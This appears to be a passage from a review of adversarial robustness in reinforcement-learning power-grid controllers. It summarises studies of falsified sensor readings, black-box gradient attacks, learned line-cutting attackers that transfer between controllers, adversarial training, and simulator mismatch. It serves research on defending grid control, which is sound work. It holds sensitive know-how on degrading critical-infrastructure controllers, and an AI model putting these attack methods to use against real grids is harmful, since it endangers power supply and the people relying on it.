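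Although PGD caused more voltage violations, FGSM lowered the reward more. The average daily reward fell from −7.11 to −23.34 under FGSM and to −19.96 under PGD. The reward combines voltage deviations with switching and losses, so a controller that keeps switching its devices can score worse than one that lets more voltages leave the permitted range. Reward is therefore not a measure of safety. The number of violations is also an incomplete measure, because a voltage 5.1% above nominal counts the same as one 15% above. To judge the danger to equipment, an operator would also need to know how large the violations were and how long they lasted.

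### Attacks with less knowledge of the controller

Hiding the neural network does not prevent gradient attacks. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, estimated the gradient by feeding a controller slightly different observations and comparing its responses:

gᵢ ≈ [L(s + heᵢ) − L(s − heᵢ)] / 2h

Here L measures the attacker's success, h is a small number, and eᵢ means that only input i changes. This takes two queries per input, and a rough estimate is enough because the attack uses only the sign of each result. Finding the changes for one time step took less than half a second.

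Chen, Arnold and colleagues tested this black-box attack on voltage control in grids of 6 and 39 buses. They used changes of up to 5%, chosen to push the controller's action as far as possible from its normal choice. On the 39-bus grid, the reward of one learned controller fell from −2.91 to −15.44 and that of another from −1.42 to −8.21. The reward of a conventional controller, which optimises its actions using a simplified grid model, fell only from −1.41 to −2.44. Random noise of the same size did far less damage, and the first learned controller scored better with noise than without. The scores varied widely across the 200 test cases, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain, but on both grids the learned controllers lost much more reward than the conventional one.

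A second attack targeted one line in the 6-bus grid. It made the controller charge a battery during peak demand, which overloaded the line for more than 8 of the 24 hours tested.

The same paper reports results for switching in the L2RPN environment, where the average reward fell from 202 to 169 with random noise and to 42 under attack, a loss of 79%. The controller had given its best few actions very similar scores, so small changes in the observation were enough to reorder them. The drop in reward shows that the attack often led the controller to choose worse actions, not just equally good alternatives. However, the controller was weak even without an attack, surviving only about 18 steps on average, or an hour and a half of simulated time, so the result is weak evidence of how an attack would affect the programs that win the competitions.

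Zheng, Yan and colleagues (*Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization*, 2021) also attacked learned switching controllers, on grids of 14 and 118 buses. They searched for the changes in the data that would reduce performance the most, and found that it could drop significantly. According to Chen, Arnold and colleagues, this attack requires full knowledge of the neural network. Zheng and colleagues also proposed several indices to identify dangerous changes. Performance suffered most when one of these indices was abnormal, so operators could perhaps use it as a warning signal.

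Stronger attacks may be easier to notice. *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025) examined a controller that keeps voltage and frequency stable in a microgrid, a small grid that can run on its own. In simulations, subtle manipulations significantly worsened control without alerting conventional monitoring systems. Large changes to the sensor readings left the controller without usable information about the microgrid's state, but operators could detect them more easily. Attacks on both readings and commands had severe effects and briefly destabilised voltage and frequency.

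### Training the controller against an attacker

Adversarial training means training a controller while an attacker disturbs it, so that it learns to cope. For falsified observations, the objective is

max over π of min over ν of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where π is the controller's policy, ν is an attacker's rule for choosing false observations within the budget, and E stands for the average over many runs. The inner part finds the attacker that does the most damage to a given policy. The outer part finds the policy that does best against its own worst attacker. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large neural network, so in practice a method such as PGD stands in for the worst attacker.

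Chung and Zhang's controller trained for 9,000 simulated days. After the first 1,000, the training program began replacing the observation that followed an action with a falsified one, half of the time. The controller learned the value of an action from

r + γ max Q(s′_adv, a′)

where r is the reward for the action, s′_adv is the falsified next observation and a′ the action that follows. An action thus earns a high value only if the controller can still do well when the next reading is false.

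They held back the attacks at first because strong attacks early in training can make learning unstable. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same difficulty more generally. The effects of false observations build up over a run, so an attack that is too strong can make the task impossible and leave the controller nothing to learn from. The controller also learns little from an attack that is too weak.

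Chung and Zhang trained one controller against FGSM and another against PGD, then exposed each to both attacks.

| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Average reward per day | Voltage violations in 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | −7.11 | 650 |
| None | FGSM | −23.34 | 3,000 |
| None | PGD | −19.96 | 5,437 |
| FGSM | FGSM | −9.43 | 0 |
| FGSM | PGD | −10.35 | 257 |
| PGD | FGSM | −9.16 | 0 |
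| PGD | PGD | −8.49 | 0 |

Both forms of training helped a great deal, but only the controller trained against PGD avoided violations under both attacks. Mądry and colleagues had found a sharper difference in image recognition. When trained with large perturbation budgets, their FGSM-trained networks learned to handle the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD.

Adversarial training did not reduce the voltage controllers' performance in normal operation. Without an attack, they scored −6.88 after FGSM training and −6.73 after PGD training, slightly better than the ordinary controller's −7.11. However, it increased device wear. The PGD-trained controller switched devices 8.69 times per hour under FGSM attacks, about 40% more than under PGD attacks.

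### How much the absence of violations proves

The attacker in this test could change voltage readings by up to 0.1 per unit, the full width of the permitted band from 0.95 to 1.05. That is enough to make a voltage at the upper limit look like one at the lower limit, so the readings gave the controller very little information. The PGD-trained controller still had no violations under this attack, while the ordinary controller had 650 even with accurate readings.

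One possible explanation is that the trained controller relied mainly on the battery charge and device settings, which the attacker could not alter. Another is that some cautious settings keep this network within its limits for all the loads in the test. In either case, the ordinary controller was probably a poor baseline. Testing a controller that receives no voltage readings would show how much of the improvement comes from learning to handle false ones.

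The attack may also be unrealistic, because it can move the readings at two neighbouring buses in opposite directions by 10% each, which hardly ever happens in a real network. The consistency check of state estimation would reject many such combinations, at least where there are enough meters. A budget based on data would be less arbitrary. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Optimization in Active Distribution System* (2024) uses the same decision process but bases the range of false observations on the uncertainty in the power entering and leaving the network at each bus. Its method, conformal prediction, uses past errors to set a range that should contain the true value with a chosen frequency. This suits ordinary uncertainty better than deliberate attacks, because an attacker does not have to stay within the range of past errors.

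Giving the attacker full knowledge of the controller makes the test harder and so strengthens the result. But PGD does not make the best use of this knowledge, because it chooses each false observation without planning ahead. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker over whole runs. On a simulated four-legged robot, the strongest earlier attack had cut the reward from 5,687 to 268. The trained attacker cut it to −872 and made the robot walk backwards. When the robot had a defence, the trained attacker cut the reward to 2,511, compared with 3,412 under the earlier attack. The trained attacker needed only to try out falsifications and see the results, without access to the robot's neural network.

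A similar attacker could falsify a grid's voltage readings in the morning so that the controller empties batteries it will need in the evening. Chung and Zhang did not test this kind of attacker, so their result shows robustness to two particular attack methods, not to every falsification within the budget.

They also used the same budget of 0.1 in training and testing. Mądry and colleagues found that a network for recognising handwritten digits withstood changes up to the size used in its training, but its accuracy fell sharply when the changes were slightly larger. The voltage controller might likewise fail at 0.12, or if the attacker also falsified the battery readings. Tests with several budgets would show whether its performance declines gradually or collapses.

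Adversarial training has worked much less well in some other tasks. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested a similar method on video games, attacking half of the frames during training. In Pong, both the ordinary player and the adversarially trained one lost every point under PGD. A third player, trained with a penalty for any change in its preferred action when the observation changed slightly, won every point under the same attack. Voltage control may be easier to defend than Pong, or the later start of the attacks in Chung and Zhang's training may have helped. Some of the difference between 257 violations and none could also be luck, because the outcome of reinforcement learning varies between training runs and Chung and Zhang trained only one controller of each kind. Because of this variation, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 controllers for each method in their 2021 study and reported the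 one with median robustness.

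## How do learned controllers cope when an attacker disconnects lines?

An attacker who disconnects a line damages the grid itself, while the controller's readings can stay accurate. In the model of falsified observations, the false reading affected only the choice of action. Here the attacker's cut, b, affects the physics, so the next state s′ follows the probability

p(s′ | s, a, b)

where s is the true state and a is the controller's action. Detectors of false data are no help, because nothing is false. But a controller that tries out its actions in a simulator first, as most competition entries do, now starts from the right picture of the grid. This kind of attack is also closer to the one on Ukraine in 2015, in which outsiders operated circuit breakers remotely.

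The controller has little time to respond. Suppose again that losing a neighbouring line raises the flow on a 100-megawatt line from 70 megawatts to 110. The controller has to relieve the line before it disconnects too. If the controller had moved 15 megawatts to other paths beforehand, the flow would have risen only to 95. Engineers call action after the cut "corrective control" and action before it "preventive control". A controller trained only on undisturbed days is unlikely to learn preventive control, because keeping spare capacity never increases its reward.

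### The random opponent in the competitions

Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, describe the opponent that the L2RPN organisers introduced in late 2020. They wanted controllers to learn the N-1 criterion during training, because simulating every possible loss over many hours ahead takes too long during operation. Ideally, the controller's policy π and the opponent's policy ψ would each be the best answer to the other:

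π* = argmax over π of E[Σ Rₜ | π, ψ*]

ψ* = argmin over ψ of E[Σ Rₜ | π*, ψ]

where Rₜ is the controller's reward at step t. No other opponent could then do more damage to π* than ψ* does. However, the organisers needed one fixed opponent for all entrants, and training one would have required a range of reliable controllers for it to practise on. They therefore wrote a simple random rule.

The opponent may cut one line in each 24-hour period, at a random moment, and the line stays out for four hours. It can choose among only ten lines, all of which also go out of service for maintenance, so the controllers already have some practice at losing them. Each attack uses one unit of a budget that grows slowly with time. The opponent picks a line with probability proportional to the line's present loading divided by its average loading. For example, if two lines are both at 0.6 and their averages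 are 0.5 and 0.8, their weights are 1.2 and 0.75, so the first is 1.6 times as likely to be cut. This rule favours lines that are more heavily loaded than usual but still spreads the attacks over all ten.

The organisers deliberately kept the opponent mild. According to *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), which describes the following year's contest, a very aggressive opponent would make the task unrealistic and discourage people from entering, while controllers would adapt to a predictable opponent's pattern of attacks. Opponents are also useful in training for a reason that has little to do with attackers. In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025) point out that a controller otherwise practises repeatedly on the same recorded days, and that unexpected disconnections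 add variety.

### Did the opponent teach the N-1 criterion?

Omnes, Marot and Donnot tested four leading competition entries with and without the opponent. On their scale, doing nothing scores 0 and completing a scenario scores at least 80. The three entries from the contest with the opponent scored 64 to 74 without it and 45 to 61 with it. The fourth entry, from an earlier contest without an opponent, dropped from 58 to 19. This suggests that training against the opponent helped, but Omnes and colleagues caution that they had only one strong entry from the earlier contest. The entries also came from different teams, so they differed in more than their training.

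A second test measured preventive control directly. At every step, Omnes and colleagues simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and calculated

Σ wⱼ Sⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(−λ(j − 1)/(n − 1))

where n is the number of lines and Sⱼ is 1 if losing line j causes no overload and 0 if it does. The lines are in order from worst to best, and λ is set so that the worst fifth of them carry 95% of the weight. With ten lines, a single dangerous one therefore costs about 78% of the score, whereas in a plain average it would cost 10%.

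One of the three entries from the competition with the opponent had the highest score in almost all of the 24 week-long scenarios. It was less likely to suffer an overload after the loss of any of the ten lines than a simple program that only reconnects lost lines. The other two entries did little better than the simple program, although they had done far better in the competition. Omnes and colleagues think these two relied on corrective control, which this test does not measure. Surviving the opponent is thus weak evidence that a controller keeps the grid N-1 secure. The test also does not cover the other 49 lines on this grid.

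### An attacker that learns where to cut

*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) replaced the random rule with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. This attacker observes the grid, chooses a line and receives the negative of the controller's reward, while the controller's policy stays fixed. It may cut one line every 50 steps (roughly four hours) and can choose from about a sixth of the lines, excluding any whose loss caused an immediate blackout. The main tests ran ten scenarios of up to 864 steps (three days) on a part of the standard 118-bus grid with 36 substations and 59 lines.

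PARL, the controller that had won the late-2020 contest, survived all 864 steps without attacks. It lasted 104 steps on average when an attacker cut lines at random, and 7 steps, or 35 minutes of simulated time, against the learned attacker. Only one cut fits in a run that short, and Pan and colleagues report that the learned attacker usually caused a blackout with a single cut.

The attacker's skill mattered less for KAIST, the winner of the earlier 2020 contest. Its average survival fell from 738 steps to 55 under random cuts and to 35 under cuts chosen by a learned attacker. Most of this controller's weakness was therefore an inability to handle line losses, which storms and equipment faults can also cause.

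PARL had won against a competition opponent that attacked once a day. Pan and colleagues also tested it with attacks that favoured heavily loaded lines, much like the competition opponent's, but came every 50 steps, nearly six times as often. PARL survived 155 steps, so winning against daily attacks evidently doesn't show that a controller can withstand much more frequent ones. These attacks also did less damage to PARL than purely random ones, so a line's loading is a poor predictor of how much damage its loss will cause.

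Some of these blackouts may have been unavoidable, because no permitted action can save the grid after certain cuts. Pan and colleagues did not calculate how long a perfect controller would have survived, but their experiments with a defence show that at least part of the loss was avoidable.

### Attacks that carry over to other controllers

An attacker may not have access to the target controller, so Pan and colleagues trained attackers against one controller and tested them on others. Besides KAIST, they used NANYANG, which had come third in the same contest, and a basic controller called D3QN. The table shows the average reward and, in brackets, the average number of steps survived. A reward of 0 is equivalent to doing nothing when there is no attack, and 100 is equivalent to ideal control.

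| Controller used to train the attacker | KAIST under attack | NANYANG under attack | D3QN under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 47.9 (790) | 2.7 (451) | −80.5 (128) |
| KAIST | −81.7 (18) | −64.9 (98) | −91.2 (27) |
| NANYANG | −49.2 (118) | −50.6 (186) | −92.2 (27) |
| D3QN | −23.1 (444) | −6.8 (409) | −94.1 (25) |

Attackers trained against one controller also worked well against others. The attacker trained on KAIST did even more damage to NANYANG than the one trained on NANYANG. The attacker trained on D3QN, a weak controller, was less effective, probably because D3QN fails so easily that disconnecting almost any line is enough to defeat it. Pan and colleagues conclude that the attackers had learned which lines are critical to the grid, not just the quirks of one neural network. If so, keeping a controller's program secret offers little protection, because an attacker with a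 good model of the grid can train a substitute to practise against.

Attacks also changed the ranking of the controllers. Without attacks, KAIST had a much higher reward than NANYANG (47.9 against 2.7), but its reward was lower under the attacker trained on KAIST (−81.7 against −64.9). That comparison is a little unfair to KAIST because of the attacker's training. Under the attacker trained on NANYANG, the two rewards were almost equal. Under the attacker trained on D3QN, and so on neither of these controllers, NANYANG had the higher reward but KAIST survived slightly longer.

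A more even comparison tests each controller against the attacker trained on it. KAIST scores −81.7 and survives 18 steps, while NANYANG scores −50.6 and survives 186. The ranking is still the reverse of the one in calm conditions, so an operator who relied on the calm results would have picked the more fragile controller. Pan and colleagues suggest that NANYANG may be sturdier because it consists of two controllers and uses whichever predicts the higher reward in the current situation, but they did not test this explanation.

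### Training against one fixed attacker

Pan and colleagues then tried adversarial training on KAIST. They trained it for 100 rounds without attacks and another 100 while an attacker with a fixed policy cut lines. They did this separately with an attacker that cut lines at random, one that cut at random but favoured loaded lines, and the learned attacker. The table shows how many steps the resulting controllers survived on average.

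| Cuts during training | No attack | Random cuts | Random cuts favouring loaded lines | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned attacker | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Controllers trained with random line cuts coped better with random cuts but not with the learned attacker. Training with the learned attacker helped against both kinds of attack, and raised survival under that attacker from 46 steps to 333. It also improved performance when there was no attack: the controller completed every scenario and its reward rose from 41.2 to 56.3. The extra 100 rounds of training alone cannot explain this gain, because the controllers trained with random cuts had them too and reached only 42.2 and 44.9. A plausible reason is that a controller trained to handle the loss of critical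 lines keeps more spare capacity, which also helps on an ordinary day with high demand.

The hardened controller was still far from safe. It survived 333 steps, which means a blackout after about 28 hours. Its reward under attack was −39.0, well below what a controller that does nothing earns without attacks.

It also never faced an attacker retrained against it. Pan and colleagues tested it only against random cuts and the same learned attacker as in training. If J(θ, θ′) is the average reward when controller θ meets attacker θ′, full protection would mean solving

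max over θ of min over θ′ of J(θ, θ′)

but they kept the attacker fixed at θ′₀ and solved only

max over θ of J(θ, θ′₀)

For the resulting controller θ*, it is always true that

min over θ′ of J(θ*, θ′) ≤ J(θ*, θ′₀)

The measured result is therefore the most that the controller could achieve against its worst attacker, and the true figure may be much lower.

In an invented example, an attacker can cut line A or line B, and the controller can arrange the grid in two ways. With the first arrangement, the grid survives for 60 hours if A is cut but only 5 if B is cut. With the second, it survives for 35 hours in either case. A controller trained against an attacker who always cuts A will learn the first arrangement, and survival will fall from 60 hours to 5 when a new attacker cuts B. Training against both cuts would have led the controller to the second arrangement and a guaranteed 35 hours.

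Pan and colleagues' results hint at this. Random cuts ended the hardened controller's runs slightly sooner than the learned attacker did, after 308 steps instead of 333, though the difference could be due to chance. The attacker had learned the old controller's weak points, some of which the hardened controller probably no longer had. Retraining the attacker would have meant repeating the first half of the study with the hardened controller as the target. Pan and colleagues left the full problem for future work, citing evidence from other tasks that training both sides in turn is slow and adds little robustness.

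### Attackers that keep adapting

Before these experiments, Fischer, Memmen and colleagues (2018) had proposed in *Adversarial Resilience Learning* training attackers and defenders against each other in simulated power systems, partly to discover attacks that nobody had thought of. They also built a preliminary version.

Work outside the power sector shows that training against a single attacker is not enough. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) swapped attackers between separate training runs of the same method. Controllers trained with one attacker did well against their own but very badly against those from other runs. Controllers trained with three attackers generally coped with unfamiliar ones too. This suggests that the hardened KAIST controller's 333 steps could fall sharply against an attacker trained the same way from a different random seed.

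In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of training a controller against adaptive attackers. The controller turns two wind turbines to minimize how much the front one disturbs the wind reaching the rear one, while an attacker falsifies the sensor readings. In the first method, which they call an arms race, each new controller trains only against the latest attacker, which was trained against the previous controller. In the second, each new controller trains against a pool of all earlier attackers. In the third, the controller and attacker learn at the same time.

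The arms race produced the best controller. In its worst match against the strongest attackers from each method, it generated 7.9% more power than turbines that simply face the wind. A controller trained with random sensor noise generated 39% less than those turbines in its own worst match. But the arms race also caused some controllers to lose the ability to work with accurate sensors. Training against the pool preserved this ability better in most rounds.

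Newly trained attackers also kept beating the controllers they had trained against, so retraining the attacker is a demanding test even for controllers that have already faced several. Quick and colleagues doubt that any of the three methods would ever converge. The 7.9% gain is for one controller, chosen from a series because it did best on average against the attackers in the study, and they warn that other training runs would almost certainly give different results.

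Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, instead adapt the attack to the state of the grid. For each state, they calculate which reductions in generator output, within a limit on the total, would do the most damage. They train a controller to respond with batteries, which it does in 0.21 milliseconds. These attacks cover far more situations than one fixed pattern would. However, the calculation assumes that the batteries do nothing, so a different attack might do more damage once they respond.

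The defence against false data by Haider and colleagues adapts to its attacker. They first train an attacker against a fixed defender, then retrain the defender and let the attacker search for new weaknesses. However, the defence protects measurements and does not choose switching actions after a line is disconnected.

### Line-cutting opponents since 2021

Simulated opponents now attack more lines, but they still mostly follow fixed rules. In *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), the opponent can disconnect heavily loaded lines anywhere on the grid at every five-minute step, to imitate a spreading natural disaster. This is far harsher than disconnecting one line a day, but the opponent does not learn from the controller's responses.

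Some recent work still uses the old opponent. *A cascading policy learning framework for enhancing power grid resilience* trains and tests its controller against four-hour line disconnections with 24 hours between them. Its main measure of success is keeping the grid running for 24 hours, so a successful run may contain only one attack.

The L2RPN challenge of 2026 divides its 118-bus grid into regions, each with its own opponent. According to Krame Kadurha and colleagues, each opponent waits an average of 30 hours between attacks and cuts a line for an average of two hours. It is four times as likely to cut the most heavily loaded line on its region's list as the least loaded. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) also uses a 118-bus grid on which an opponent can cut up to three lines, one in each area. Losing three lines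 together goes beyond the N-1 criterion.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues' program completed 189 of the 208 final scenarios without any learned decision rule, though it also exploits a gap in the opponent's rules. They list training against several adversaries as future work. Pan and colleagues' study left open an experiment in which an attacker retrains against a hardened controller and chooses which lines to cut. Five years later, it still appears that nobody has published such a test of a switching controller.

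## What happens when the real grid differs from the one used in training?

A learned controller can fail without any attacker if the real grid behaves differently from the simulated one. Suppose a controller has trained on two identical parallel lines that carry 100 megawatts between them. Power divides between parallel lines in inverse proportion to their reactances, x₁ and x₂, so the first line carries

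100 · x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)

In the simulator, the lines have equal reactances and each carries 50 megawatts. If the true reactances are 1 and 1.5, the first line carries 60 megawatts and the second 40. With a limit of 55 megawatts, the first line is safe in the simulator but carries 1.09 times its limit on the real grid.

Accurate meters would read 60 megawatts, but the controller may not receive that figure, because state estimation uses the same wrong grid model. With one meter on each line and a third measuring the total, as in the earlier example, the estimate for each line is (60 + 40 + 2 × 100) / 6 = 50 megawatts. The residuals of 10 and −10 would normally set off an alarm, but the operator can't tell from the alarm whether the meters or the model are wrong, and may blame a meter and discard a correct reading.

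Even with correct readings, trying out the next action in a simulator does not help if the simulator contains the same wrong reactances.

### Where the differences come from

Line data can be wrong because records are incomplete or equipment has aged. The grid's connections change whenever operators switch a line out for maintenance or a fault disconnects it. Demand and generation also drift from the training data as customers buy electric cars and developers build solar parks.

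A control rule that works well with immediate readings can work badly when they arrive late. Suppose a controller lowers the voltage by 4% of nominal whenever it reads more than 5% above nominal. If the voltage starts at 6% above, one correction is enough, bringing it to 2% above. But if readings arrive two steps late, the controller makes three corrections before it gets a reading that shows the effect of the first, and the voltage ends up 6% below nominal.

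Other equipment may respond differently than it did in training. A controller might have learned that it has 15 minutes to relieve an overloaded line, while the real protection relay disconnects it after five. An inverter may shut down at high voltage even though the simulator assumes it will keep following commands. Some simulators leave out much of the physics of blackouts. Xie finds that safety tests pay too little attention to changed connections, communication delays and failed sensors.

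### Small errors in line data

*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of wrong line data and noisy measurements on a controller that reduces solar output, car charging and heat-pump demand when a local grid exceeds its limits. A classifier first decides whether any limit is violated, and a neural network then chooses the reductions. The study uses the layout of a real German grid and simulates a future year in 15-minute steps, with meters and controllable devices at only 10% of the buses.

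One experiment imitated inaccurate grid records by adding random errors, with a standard deviation of 5%, to the resistance, reactance and capacitance of every line. One controller trained on this altered grid and another on the original. Both were then tested on the original grid.

With accurate line data, the controller reduced the total size of the violations by 98.9%, or 98.8% with realistic measurement noise. With wrong line data, the controller reduced it by only 79.6% and left violations in 301 test cases, compared with 60 for the controller with accurate data and 726 with no control. This was partly because the classifier missed 9.2% of violations instead of 0.3%, and the controller takes no action when the classifier finds nothing wrong.

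A likely reason for the difference is that noise changes from one reading to the next, so the controller can correct its mistakes over several steps, whereas wrong line data can push every decision in the same direction. The errors seem to have made the lowest voltages look higher than they were, so the controller learned to cut too little. Another set of random errors might have made it cut too much, which would waste energy but leave fewer violations. The 79.6% is therefore the result of one set of errors, not a general estimate of what 5% errors do.

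### Connections that never appeared in training

*Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems* (Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tests how neural networks that predict power flows perform when one line is disconnected. A controller could use these networks, which don't control the grid themselves, to replace slower calculations when it trains or tries out actions. On large grids, they can be about 145 times faster than the standard method.

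The five networks were trained only on grids with every line in service. The test used 2,000 cases with an intact grid and 2,000 in which a random line might be out. The table shows the mean squared error for four of the results.

| Network | Grid | Intact grid | One line out | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerFlowNet, large | 14 buses | 0.051 | 1.467 | 29 times |
| PowerFlowNet, medium | 118 buses | 0.184 | 4.184 | 23 times |
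| ResNet, medium | 118 buses | 0.594 | 4.536 | 8 times |
| ResNet, small | 118 buses | 0.113 | 7.897 | 70 times |

Across all the networks and both grids, the squared error grew by a factor of 8 to 70, which means the typical error in a predicted current grew by a factor of about three to eight. The network that was most accurate on the intact 118-bus grid was among the worst after an outage, so accuracy on the intact grid is a poor guide for choosing a network. The standard method has almost no error, with or without an outage.

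Adding outages to the training data greatly reduced errors after an outage. On the 14-bus grid, the large PowerFlowNet's error fell from 1.467 to 0.141 when 1% of the training cases had a line out, and to 0.078 when about a tenth did. The comparison is approximate because the paper describes the test cases as single outages in one place and as a mix of single and double outages in another. The grid has only 20 lines, so 1,000 training outages would cover each line about 50 times. The networks were therefore probably tested on outages they had already seen in training, but with new patterns of demand.

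A later and larger test, *PF∆* (Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2025), has 859,800 solved cases on grids of 14 to 2,000 buses, with up to two components out of service. Training on single outages improves predictions for double outages on the same grid, but neural networks trained on one small or medium grid do poorly on larger ones.

A network's accuracy depends heavily on how far the new situation is from its training data. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) tested a network trained only on intact grids to find the cheapest safe pattern of generation. After single outages, its solutions stayed within 3% of the best cost on two datasets. On a third, where the flows had changed more, the gap reached 6.9% for a 118-bus grid. *Evaluating Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Flow Prediction* (2025) applied several networks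 to a small grid with a very different layout. One had a voltage error of 0.124 per unit, which is about 48 times its usual error and more than the width of the permitted band (0.95 to 1.05).

### Does a worse prediction mean a blackout?

de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, tested controllers directly. Their neural networks learned to copy the switching actions of programs that search through many simulated options. The training data covered the intact 14-bus grid and six versions with one line out. The researchers then disconnected either of two other lines.

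They compared an ordinary neural network, which receives the grid as a long list of numbers, with graph neural networks, which pass information between connected parts of the grid. One graph network received only the existing connections, and another also received the connections that switching could create. The table shows how often each network chose the same action as the search program and how many simulated days it completed with the unfamiliar outages.

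| Neural network | Same action, familiar grids | Same action, unfamiliar outages | Days completed | Days completed with simulator check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.6% | 34.7% | 83.7% | 87.9% |
| Graph, present connections | 73.0% | 61.1% | 86.1% | 89.3% |
| Graph, present and possible connections | 78.5% | 65.1% | 88.0% | 91.5% |
| Graph, trained on the two outages | not reported | 80.7% | 92.7% | 95.0% |

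The ordinary network matched the search program's actions less than half as often as before, yet it still completed 84% of the days, compared with 54% for doing nothing. A different action is often good enough, so prediction accuracy makes the danger look greater than it is. Unfamiliar outages still led to more failures. The better graph network failed on 12% of days, compared with 7.3% for the version trained on those outages.

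The simulator check simulates the proposed action and rejects it if it causes an overload. A more thorough version switches to a full N-1 search whenever a line exceeds its limit, which raised the better graph network's result to 95.4% of days. That search takes 4.7 seconds on an ordinary processor, versus about 16 milliseconds for the simple check. In these tests, the simulator had the correct line data and included the outage. With the wrong reactances from the two-line example, the check would approve the action that causes the overload.

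*Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch* (2026) reports smaller losses for battery controllers. Their average accuracy mostly stayed close to its original level when the researchers rearranged distribution networks of 34 and 69 buses, but that level was only 75% on the smaller network and 55% on the larger one.

Information about the grid's layout can help a controller deal with new outages. *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks* (2026) added a summary of the network's shape to the input of a controller that restores power. In 100 outage scenarios not used in training, this controller supplied 4 to 6% more energy and caused 6 to 8% fewer voltage violations than one without the summary.

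A more detailed representation of the grid does not always improve a controller's performance. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer, 2026) compared ten ways of presenting the same 14-bus grid to a graph neural network, with five training runs for each. Networks given a compact version with one node per busbar in use completed 96.7% of the test episodes, while those given a node for every generator, load and line completed 86.7%. An ordinary neural network averaged 92.9%, but its results varied most between training runs.

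The test episodes used new demand and generation series on the same grid, so they show how well the controllers handle new days but not which version would cope best with unfamiliar connections.

### Training on many possible grids

Engineers who do not know the exact properties of a grid can train a controller on many versions of it. Domain randomisation draws new values for the uncertain properties, such as line reactances, at the start of each training run. If ξ stands for these properties and J(π, ξ) for the total reward of policy π on that version of the grid, training seeks

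max over π of E[J(π, ξ)]

where E is the average over the versions. Worst-case training instead maximises the reward on the worst version in Ξ, the set of versions that the engineers consider possible. It has the same form as adversarial training, with an unfavourable grid in place of the attacker.

The two methods can lead to different decisions. Suppose a controller chooses how much power to send through the two parallel lines, each with a limit of 55 megawatts. There is a 90% chance that the lines have equal reactances and a 10% chance that their reactances are 1 and 1.5. Together, the lines can carry 110 megawatts in the first case. In the second, they can carry 55 / 0.6, or about 91.7 megawatts, because the line with the lower reactance carries 60% of the power. The reward is one point per megawatt, minus 100 points for an overload.

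Sending 110 megawatts overloads the first line on one grid in ten. With a 100-point penalty per overload, it still scores 110 − 0.1 × 100 = 100 points on average, compared with 91.7 for the safe choice, so a controller trained on the average sends 110 megawatts. Raising the penalty to 200 points lowers that average to 90 and makes the safe choice better. A good average can therefore hide a rare failure unless the penalty is large enough.

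Worst-case training gives 91.7 megawatts with either penalty. This leaves 18.3 megawatts of capacity unused on the nine grids in ten that could have carried more. The training also protects only against the versions in Ξ. If the second reactance is actually 2, the first line carries two thirds of the power, or 61 megawatts, and overloads.

However, randomising over wide ranges makes learning harder and less stable and tends to produce overcautious controllers, according to *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns vehicles. A controller that uses past readings could avoid some of this caution. It could send a little power, read a 60/40 split, and work out from that which grid it is on.

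Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, measured how randomisation affects neural networks that predict power flows. They multiplied the electrical properties of each line by a random factor during training on a 118-bus grid, then tested the networks on an unseen 500-bus grid. Randomisation reduced one network's error by 54.6%, and by 41.6% when that network trained on three smaller grids together. A network that ignores line properties did not improve significantly.

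Adding more random outages had mixed results and sometimes increased the error. This does not contradict the large gain that Dogoulis and colleagues found, because Sanghi and colleagues' training data already contained up to two outages, and the extra ones could produce grids that cannot operate. Sanghi and colleagues also tested on a different grid from those used in training. Even training on all three smaller grids did not match training on the 500-bus grid itself.

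### Preparing for uncertain demand and solar output

The uncertainty may be in tomorrow's demand and sunshine rather than in the power lines. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Optimization in Active Distribution System* gives a voltage controller the forecast and both ends of a 95% range calculated by conformal prediction. The neural network learns from these ranges how cautious to be. Although the method starts from a worst-case formula, it does not search for the worst case during training.

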